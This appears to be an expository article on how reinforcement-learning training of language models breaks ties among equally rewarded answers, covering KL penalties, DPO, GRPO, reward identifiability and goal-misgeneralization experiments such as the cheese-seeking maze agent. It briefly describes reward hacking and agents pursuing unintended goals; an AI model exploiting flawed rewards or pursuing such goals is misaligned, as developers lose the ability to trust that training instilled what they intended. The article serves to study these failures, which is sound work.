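# Tie-breaking among equally rewarded behaviors as a source of unintended values in AI models

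## How training scores a model's behavior and what it leaves open

Tie-breaking is the process that determines which behavior an AI language model adopts when its training scores several behaviors equally. Developers turn a language model into an assistant largely by having people or programs score its answers and using an algorithm to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores rank some behaviors above others but leave the rest tied. The model still has to produce an answer when behaviors are tied, and that answer may depend on things that nobody chose.

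*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten reward models, which are networks that give each answer a numerical score. The researchers had each model score every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model gave its highest score to "LOVE" and another to "freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The two had started out as different language models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Since both learned from the same raters' labels, those labels alone cannot explain why their top answers differed.

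### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model first learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting base model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base and the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

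The base model assigns some probability to every possible answer before anyone scores any of them. These probabilities and the associations behind them are its pretraining prior.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and continue the same next-token training on them. They count the model's errors only on the answers, so it learns to reply rather than predict users' questions. Lambert puts the number of examples at about 10,000 for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the early recipe, and about a million for Tülu 3. Training raises the probability of the demonstrated answer, but a demonstration includes no score or comparison, so it provides no information about whether another answer would have been just as good.

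### Preference pairs and the reward model

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The rater may be a person or another language model. A single mark has to cover accuracy, tone, length, format and anything else that swayed the rater.

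Only some interfaces let the rater call a pair even. Lambert's *Lecture 8* contrasts a five-point scale, which has a middle option for answers of about the same quality, with an eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude. The eight-point scale has no middle option, so the rater must favor one answer. Almost everyone reduces the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training on them.

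A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects such pairs to scores. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two answers, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of an answer. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a rater picks the first answer over the second:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero into exactly one half. For example, in the scores that Christian and colleagues published in 2025, the Llama-based model gave "freedom" 3.359 and "LOVE" 3.250, a difference of 0.109. Since $\sigma(0.109) \approx 0.53$, the formula predicts that a rater would pick "freedom" over "LOVE" about 53 times in 100.

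The same model gave lower-case "love" a score of only 2.281, and "freedom" would win against that spelling about 75 times in 100. Capitalizing the word raised its score by 0.969, roughly nine times the gap between "freedom" and "LOVE". Because the scores change this much with spelling, it would be rash to treat them as a considered ranking of love and freedom.

The reward model itself is usually a copy of the language model after fine-tuning on demonstrations, with a small added layer that outputs one number for a prompt and its answer. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it reduces the loss

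$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. The labels can therefore fix how far apart two answers stand and never how high they stand together. For two answers that no rater compared, even the distance comes from whatever the network has generalized out of other comparisons and out of its pretraining.

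### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Once developers have a reward model, they use it to train the language model by reinforcement learning. At this stage the language model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The cycle then repeats with new answers from the updated policy.

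Training can score an answer only if the model produces it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reproducing one exact movie quotation, with no credit for near misses. A model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5 percent of the time learned to produce it reliably, after some 40 training steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5 percent never learned it. With partial credit for similar strings, training could also instill behavior that the starting model almost never showed. Reinforcement learning of this kind thus changes a distribution that pretraining and fine-tuning have already shaped, and the form of the reward determines how far training can move the model from that distribution.

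Developers commonly limit the departure on purpose. They keep a fixed copy of the starting model, the reference model, and subtract a cost that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the copy's. The policy $\pi$ is then trained toward the largest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \,\big]$$

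Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts and $x$ a prompt from it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, in the first term over prompts and over the answers $y$ that the policy gives to them, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for an answer. $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the policy's distribution over answers to the prompt, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$ is the reference model's. The number $\beta$, which the developers choose, sets the weight of the second term, the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

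$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy has moved to 90 percent and 10 percent. The divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.37$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.037 points of reward. The move raises the objective only if the favored answer scores more than about 0.09 points higher than the other. If the two answers earn the same reward, the move incurs the penalty without increasing the reward. In general, the exact solution of the objective keeps the reference model's relative odds between answers of equal reward.

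According to Clay and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy's language fluent and to discourage reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores through flaws in the reward. Christian and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, use $1/\beta$ where Lambert uses $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty in their paper and a strong one in Lambert's text.

Not every training recipe includes the term. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes reinforcement learning without it and calls the omission common practice. According to the report, the policy could change more freely without it, and training stayed stable.

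Many developers now also replace the reward model, at least for mathematics and code, with a program that checks whether an answer is right. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers could automatically check answers to every training prompt for the Mellum 2 model, so they did not need a learned scorer, whose errors might overwhelm the signal. If the program gives only a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for an incorrect one, all correct answers to a prompt earn the same reward, however much they differ in other ways.

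### DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model or newly sampled answers. For each pair, it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, after dividing each probability by the reference model's. In the Bradley-Terry loss, $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ replaces the reward, so DPO targets the same KL-penalized objective in fewer steps.

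Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples and scores answers, but unlike some older algorithms, it doesn't train an extra network to estimate the expected reward. It compares a group of answers to a single prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

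### Where the scores do not differ

All these scoring methods depend on differences between answers. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two answers' scores, and DPO does the same with log-ratios in place of scores. In the KL-penalized objective, adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt raises every policy's average reward on that prompt by ten, so it gives no policy an advantage.

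In GRPO, four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an average reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one of the two correct answers is blunt and the other warm, both receive +1, so the reward doesn't favor either tone. If all four answers are correct, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

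This second case is common enough that engineers consider it a nuisance. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a modified version of GRPO, reports that the share of prompts on which every sampled answer is correct keeps growing during training. These prompts take up room in a batch but provide no gradient, the signal the algorithm uses to adjust parameters. DAPO's remedy is to sample extra prompts and discard those whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes the same problem and builds on the same remedy. The filter saves computation, but the correct answers within each remaining group still receive equal rewards.

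Developers should sometimes want a reward model to give different answers similar scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models, includes the request "Name a color of the rainbow". The request has seven correct answers, and a sound reward model should score all seven well above any wrong answer without strongly favoring one over another. Training a policy on such scores clearly pushes it away from "brown" but not toward "red" or "green", though the policy will still name some color.

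Training can change a model's behavior even where the reward doesn't score it, and may leave the model with a marked preference there. The same parameters produce all of a model's answers, so an update that rewards accuracy on one prompt may shift the tone of replies to another. If training includes a KL penalty, it also affects answers whose rewards are equal.

### The thesis

Tie-breaking affects the values of AI models only if three claims are all true, and any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

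The first claim is that real training sometimes rewards behaviors equally even when the difference between them matters. If raters, reward models and checking programs ranked the options in nearly every choice a model faces, or scored them equally only in trivial choices such as red or green, there would be little to explain.

The second claim is that something systematic breaks the ties. This tie-breaker might be the training algorithm, the raters' habits or the pretraining prior. If chance alone broke the ties, repeated training runs from the same starting model would not consistently favor the same behaviors.

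The third claim is that the resulting tendency can act as a value outside training. Many tendencies that the training signal neither favored nor penalized may be only quirks of wording. To act as a value, a tendency would have to steer the model's choices across situations unlike those seen in training, including ones where the developers would have cared about the outcome if they had thought to score it.

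## What counts as a tie

Two answers to a prompt tie when the training signal gives them the same score, so that $r(x,y_1) = r(x,y_2)$. Two policies tie when they earn the same average reward over the situations that training visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_1(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_2(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big]$$

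The definition leaves out the KL penalty, which counts as a tie-breaker because it can separate behaviors that earn equal reward. Every tie is also relative to a particular signal and set of training situations. If developers add a prompt on which only one of two tied policies earns reward, the tie ends, even though neither policy has changed.

### Four kinds of tie

The simplest tie is between answers that earn equal reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a small example with five possible answers, three of which a checking program accepts. The starting model gives the accepted answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. A policy that always produces the first of them earns the maximum average reward of 1. A policy that keeps all three in their original proportions also earns 1, as does any other mixture of the three, so infinitely many policies earn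 the maximum.

Raters can also produce a tie. Suppose 100 people compare a brief answer with a detailed one. If they all find the two equally good and pick at random, about 50 will choose each. The split is the same if half of them strongly prefer brevity and the other half strongly prefer detail. In both cases the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, so a reward model trained on these labels cannot distinguish indifference from disagreement. A policy that settles on one style will bother half the raters if they disagree, but none if they are indifferent. An even split also requires that raters share no habit unrelated to quality, such as typicality bias, a slight preference for familiar wording.

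Other ties concern situations that never came up in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. The agent earned reward for each chest it opened, and each opening used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. No training maze had surplus keys, so the reward never favored collecting them over leaving them.

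Finally, different rules or motives can lead to the same rewarded behavior. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had language models act as dispatchers who choose a ship for a trading run. A dispatcher could aim for the highest profit or follow a charter of seven rules. The researchers first put the models through midtraining, a stage of further training on ordinary documents, which here described dispatchers with one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose profit 92 percent of the time. Both had seen the same fine-tuning examples, so the difference must have come from midtraining.

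Ties between rules matter most for values because a rule also covers cases outside training. These ties usually occur together with unsampled situations, since two rules that produce the same behavior throughout training can differ only in situations outside it.

### Many reward functions fit the same labels

Reward functions can tie too, when they fit the same data equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function partially identifiable if even unlimited data would leave several candidates. The paper groups reward functions that would generate the same data. A sound learning algorithm will find the group that contains the true reward function, but it may return any member of that group.

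Suppose the true scores of answers A, B and C are 2, 1.5 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters pick A over B about 62 percent of the time, B over C about 82 percent and A over C about 88 percent. The table compares four sets of scores with three kinds of data.

| Scores of A, B, C | Fits the ranking A, B, C | Fits the choice rates for all pairs | Fits the choice rate for A and B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
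| 2, 1.5, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 12, 11.5, 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2, 0.1, 0 | yes | no | no |
| 2, 1.5, 50 | no | no | yes |

If raters compare every pair often enough to reveal the exact choice rates, the reward function is known except for an added constant, which is harmless. Skalse and colleagues stress that ambiguity is a problem only if the remaining candidate reward functions lead to different outcomes when used.

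Raters who never made a mistake would provide less information, because their choices would reveal the order of the answers but not the distances between them. For example, a reward function that scores answers A, B and C at 2, 1.5 and 0 ranks them the same way as one that scores them at 2, 0.1 and 0. A policy that gives A or C with equal probability earns an average of 1 under both, but a policy that always gives B earns 1.5 under the first and 0.1 under the second, so which policy is better depends on the reward function.

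The last row is the most worrying. If nobody compares C with anything, a score of 50 for C fits the labels as well as a score of 0. The reward model will still output some score for C, and reinforcement learning will treat it like any other score, so a tie between reward functions can strongly influence the policy.

Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about learning a reward in one environment and using it in another. If the two environments lead to very different situations, they write, the learned reward will mostly depend on the algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They prove that for some kinds of data, including expert demonstrations, even small changes to the environment can have this effect. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. An expert acts the same way whether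 X and Y are worth 1 and 1 or 10 and −8, because both pairs average 1. If X becomes 90 percent likely, the averages become 1 and 8.2.

These theorems assume unlimited data and people who choose exactly as the formula describes. Real labels are limited and don't fit the formula exactly, so they allow more ties than the theorems suggest.

### Wrong rewards and neglected features

An intended and an unintended behavior tie when they earn the same reward. If the unintended behavior earns more, the reward is wrong and can lead to reward hacking. Further training then makes the unintended behavior more likely, whereas the reward favors neither of two tied behaviors. Langosco and colleagues draw a related distinction between agents that behave badly but score well by exploiting a wrong reward, and agents that learned a different objective from a correct reward and score poorly once they reach a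 setting where that objective diverges from the intended one.

Developers can correct a wrong reward by changing the scores, but to resolve a tie they need to add training situations in which the tied behaviors earn different rewards, or choose a tie-breaker they like.

Features that the reward ignores are a harder case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an objective that counts only some of the attributes people care about. They prove that if optimizing this objective settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because the attributes compete for limited resources and any resources used for an omitted attribute could have raised a counted one.

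Suppose a reward model scores answers of up to 300 words by how many facts they contain and gives no credit for warnings. Each warning takes up words that could have held another fact, so the highest-scoring answers contain no warnings. Warnings are tied only if an answer can include them without displacing anything that earns reward. The distinction matters in practice because competition for space pushes an ignored feature in a predictable direction, and a tie does not.

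### Why a near-tie behaves differently

In a near-tie, two scores differ by less than the error of the rater or reward model. A sensible person would treat the answers as equal, but a training algorithm works with the numbers. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective gives two answers the odds

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \; e^{\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right)/\beta}$$

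If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, whatever the value of $\beta$. But the Llama-based reward model scored "freedom" 0.109 higher than "LOVE". With $\beta = 0.1$, that gap multiplies the odds in favor of "freedom" by about 3. With $\beta = 0.01$, it multiplies them by about 54,000, so a difference that may be pure error decides nearly every answer.

Dymetman shows the same effect for whole policies. As the penalty on distance from the starting model weakens, any difference in average reward eventually outweighs that distance, so distance decides only between policies of exactly equal reward. In the five-answer example, one policy gives acceptable answers 93 percent of the time and nearly keeps their original proportions. Another gives acceptable answers 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on one of them. The published probabilities imply that the objective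 favors the more varied policy when the penalty weight $\beta$ is above about 0.064 and the concentrated policy when it is below that.

GRPO can magnify the small reward difference in a near-tie even if $\beta$ stays the same, because it divides by the spread of the rewards in the group. In a group of two answers with rewards of 3.359 and 3.250, the advantages are +1 and −1, just as they would be for rewards of 1 and 0.

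Two rules are nearly tied when only a few training examples separate them. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of their 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with cases that favored the motive opposed to the one midtraining had encouraged. The charter-trained model then followed the charter 13 percent of the time, down from 90 percent, and the profit-trained model chose profit 46 percent of the time, down from 92 percent. A few examples may therefore override a tie-breaker that looks strong when the data favor neither rule. Developers who rely on a tie-breaker would need to know that their data contain no such examples, which is hard to verify in a large dataset.

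### The maze-solving mouse

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally. In this failure, an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. In one video game, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced this failure.

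The training method gave the agent two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. In a further test, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the actor still went through the wall in all 114 trials in which it reached it. The two parts had learned different substitutes for "reach the coin" from the same experience, which suggests that inductive bias depends on the part of the system as well as on the data.

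In a well-known experiment, researchers trained a simulated mouse in a maze where the cheese was always in the top-right corner, so "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. In a variant, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The researchers saw consistent behavior across training runs with different random seeds, so chance in a single run is a poor explanation.

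The corner experiment can also be changed gradually from a tie to a near-tie. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the maze in new code and places the cheese at random with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise in a fixed corner. At $\alpha = 0$ the two rules tie. At $\alpha = 0.02$ the corner rule misses the cheese in slightly under 2 percent of mazes, because a random position is occasionally the corner.

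Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of networks with the cheese anywhere inside a square region at the top right of the maze, and enlarged the region from one network to the next. Networks trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese in fully random mazes, but the networks still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward.

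In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network whose training region was five squares by five. They selected about 5,200 test mazes in which the cheese lay outside that region and the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. In the rest, it often headed for the corner, and sometimes it reached neither.

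The choice was far from random, since a simple statistical model could use three distances to predict with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The mouse was more likely to reach it when the cheese was close to the top right or to the fork in the path. The cheese's straight-line distance from the fork mattered even after the researchers accounted for walking distance, although an agent that maximized reward would generally consider only walking distance. The researchers also found eleven channels inside the network that tracked the cheese, and they could often send the mouse to a different place by changing one of 32,768 internal values. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursued several goals, depending on the context.

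### Whether reward comes first

One objection to the idea of tie-breaking comes from the five-by-five maze. In a strict version of the idea, training first selects the policies that earn the most reward, and inductive bias then determines which of these the model learns. When the cheese may be in any of 25 squares, going to the corner often earns nothing, so strict selection should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese, but it did not. According to the objection, the network learned several partial goals, some of which would not maximize reward on their own, so inductive bias must have done more than break ties.

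In an earlier online post about the same project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Alex Turner interprets the results similarly. He infers that the network had not learned just one misgeneralizing goal, and he connects this with shard theory, the view that training produces many small goals, each of which becomes active in situations like those where the network earned reward before.

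As the objection says, "reach the corner" does not tie with "reach the cheese" in this maze. But during training, the network reached the cheese in nearly every episode, and the cheese was always in the top-right region. The rule "go to the cheese if it is in the top-right region, and otherwise head for the top right" earns as much training reward as "always go to the cheese", because its second half never applies in training. The test mazes all had cheese outside the region, so the mouse's failures there are still compatible with strict selection among tied policies.

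Evidence from inside the network fits such a compound rule. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, an online report on the same network, identifies channels in a late layer that correspond to directions of movement. These channels point to the cheese when it is in the top-right region, but often point to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. Still, "nearly every episode" does not prove that the network earned the maximum possible reward, and the maze cannot show that reward took strict priority.

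One reply to the objection is that hardly anyone holds the strict view. If a perfect fit to the training data always came first, training would nearly always produce a network that simply memorized the data, and few researchers predict that. Anyone who gives this reply concedes the objection's main point, that inductive biases do more than break ties. For instance, a penalty on large weights acts throughout training and can favor a simpler solution that fits slightly worse.

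How training searches for solutions also affects which of two equally rewarded policies it finds. A comment on *Models Don't Get Reward* explains that gradient descent tends to end up in broad regions where the error is fairly small rather than at isolated points where it is smallest. The comment adds that when two policies earn equal reward, training is less likely to arrive at one if a slightly less competent version of it would fail badly.

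The term "tie-breaking" is therefore accurate when behaviors earn the same reward everywhere training compares them and training has run long enough to remove those that earn less. It describes the corner-cheese maze well, and it is exact for equally rewarded behaviors in the ideal solution of the KL-penalized objective. It is a simplification when a lower-scoring behavior survives because training stopped early, rarely sampled the better alternative, or favored an easier solution. For example, calling the smaller model's failure to learn the movie quotation a broken tie would wrongly suggest that the reward was neutral.

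## How the training algorithm chooses among equally rewarded answers

When a checking program gives several right answers the same reward, the trained model still has to divide its probability among them. How it does so depends on parts of the training algorithm, such as the form of the penalty or the length of training, that developers usually choose for other reasons.

Suppose a prompt has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. Before reinforcement learning, the model gives A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.4. A and B could be two proofs of one theorem, or two pieces of financial advice that arrive at the same correct sum, one by appeal to thrift and the other by appeal to fairness. The program gives A and B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, so the average reward is the probability of a right answer. As in the five-answer example from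 Dymetman, every mixture of the right answers earns the maximum of 1, so the objective has no gradient that would move an algorithm from one mixture to another.

### What a KL penalty does to a tie

With a KL penalty, the objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the reference model. It has a single best policy, and a short calculation finds it. Consider, for one prompt, the policy that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

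$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. If we put this in place of the reward in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

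The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only policy that reaches the maximum.

In the ratio of two answers' probabilities, $Z$ cancels, which gives the odds formula used earlier for near-ties. For A and B, which earn the same reward, only the reference model's odds remain:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} = \frac{0.4}{0.2} = 2$$

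The penalty weight $\beta$ still determines how often the model is wrong. With $\beta \approx 0.56$, the best policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of C falls to about 0.00003, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probabilities of A and B approach 2/3 and 1/3. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, because sampling from the starting model and discarding the wrong answers would give the same distribution. He also proves that, of all the policies that are always right, this one has the smallest divergence from the starting model.

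A KL penalty preserves the reference model's preferences among equally rewarded answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the reference model gives one right answer 15 times as often as another, the ideal trained model will too, even with a weaker penalty. The same is true if the penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, as some implementations of GRPO may do unintentionally.

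Rewarding the model for getting at least one of several attempts right doesn't help either. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for this objective with a KL penalty. The policy has the same form as before, except that each prompt has its own effective $\beta$, which is larger for prompts the model already answers well. With four attempts and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives the wrong answer C a probability of about 0.26, which is low enough that at least one of the four attempts is right more than 99 percent of the time. A and B get about 0.50 and 0.25, so the ratio between them is still two to one.

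Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the closed-form solution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse onto a few answers, because every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective leads to collapse by design. Both are right about the formula but differ over what counts as keeping an answer. If A and B earned equal reward and the reference model favored A by 999 to 1, the penalty would keep B at one answer in a thousand, and few users would see it. The imbalance can be far greater when rewards differ slightly. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

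Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, earlier treated the reference model's influence as a bias against minority opinions when raters disagree. When $\beta = 1$, the trained model's odds between two answers are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If raters split evenly but the reference model favors one answer by 90 to 10, the trained model will too. They called the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the reference model gives one of the answers almost no probability and the raters' views stop mattering.

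To see how common such extremes are, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's probabilities within a pair were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were far more balanced. Xiao and colleagues suggest answer length as a likely cause, which weakens the finding as evidence about opinions. Each further token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so a long answer is nearly always less probable than a short one, whatever either recommends.

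### An entropy bonus gives a different answer

Some developers reward the policy for spreading its probability widely. The usual measure of spread is entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$. A KL penalty already contains such a bonus, as an identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* makes explicit:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

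The last sum favors answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. Without it, the best policy is proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and equally rewarded answers become equally probable. In the example, the probabilities of A and B each approach 1/2 as the weight of the bonus approaches zero. An engineer who replaces a KL penalty with an entropy bonus may only be trying to stabilize training, but the change also shifts the optimal ratio of A to B from 2:1 to 1:1.

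The entropy bonus splits probability evenly between strings of text, but a developer may count several strings as the same answer. If the model can write A in three ways and B in only one, and all four strings earn the same reward, each string gets a quarter of the probability, so A gets three quarters. The problem is much larger in ordinary language, because most possible strings are nonsense. Xiao and colleagues proposed an entropy-like term to fix preference collapse, but applied it only to answers whose probability under the reference model exceeded a threshold, so that the trained model would still write natural text. With this term, a measure of the distance between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The base model still has some influence, because its probabilities determine which answers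 are candidates.

### Gradient ascent without a penalty

Many current recipes use neither term. All policies that are always right then earn the same average reward. The model starts with 40 percent of its answers wrong, and the path it takes as training increases its reward determines which of these policies it reaches.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out this path for a simplified model. Each answer $i$ has its own adjustable number $z_i$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Gradient ascent on the average reward $\bar r$, in very small steps, changes each number at the rate

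$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The factor $p_i$ appears because training can reinforce an answer only when the model gives it, and the model gives common answers more often. A and B both earn 1 and the average is $p_A + p_B$, so each beats the average by $1 - p_A - p_B = p_C$. The ratio between them therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_A}{p_B} = (p_A - p_B)\, p_C$$

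At the start this is $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$. A starts ahead of B and its lead grows, although both receive the same reward. Solving the equations numerically gives the last two rows of the table.

| Policy | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 |
| KL penalty, β about 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 |
| KL penalty, β close to 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 2 |
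| Entropy bonus alone, weight close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Plain gradient ascent, when C reaches 10 percent | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| Plain gradient ascent, when C reaches 1 percent | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 | about 8 |

The models in the second and fifth rows are both 90 percent accurate, so a test that marked answers only right or wrong could not distinguish them.

For tied answers, Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling the eventual collapse onto one answer "inevitable" whatever the exploration strategy, entropy bonus or optimization algorithm. The drift is proportional to $p_C$, so it slows as the model stops making mistakes. In the example, its rate is less than 0.01 by the time C falls to 1 percent, and C takes about seven times as long to fall from 10 percent to 1 percent as from 40 percent to 10 percent. If the model never gave a wrong answer, there would be no drift.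 A developer who stops training once accuracy levels off would find that the model strongly favors A but still sometimes gives B.

The collapse does happen if training goes on forever. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, prove for a similar model of GRPO that the right answer with the highest initial probability eventually gets all the probability, unless two answers start out exactly equal. With a perfect checker and a single wrong answer, their result implies that the probabilities of the losing answers shrink slowly, roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time, rather than exponentially.

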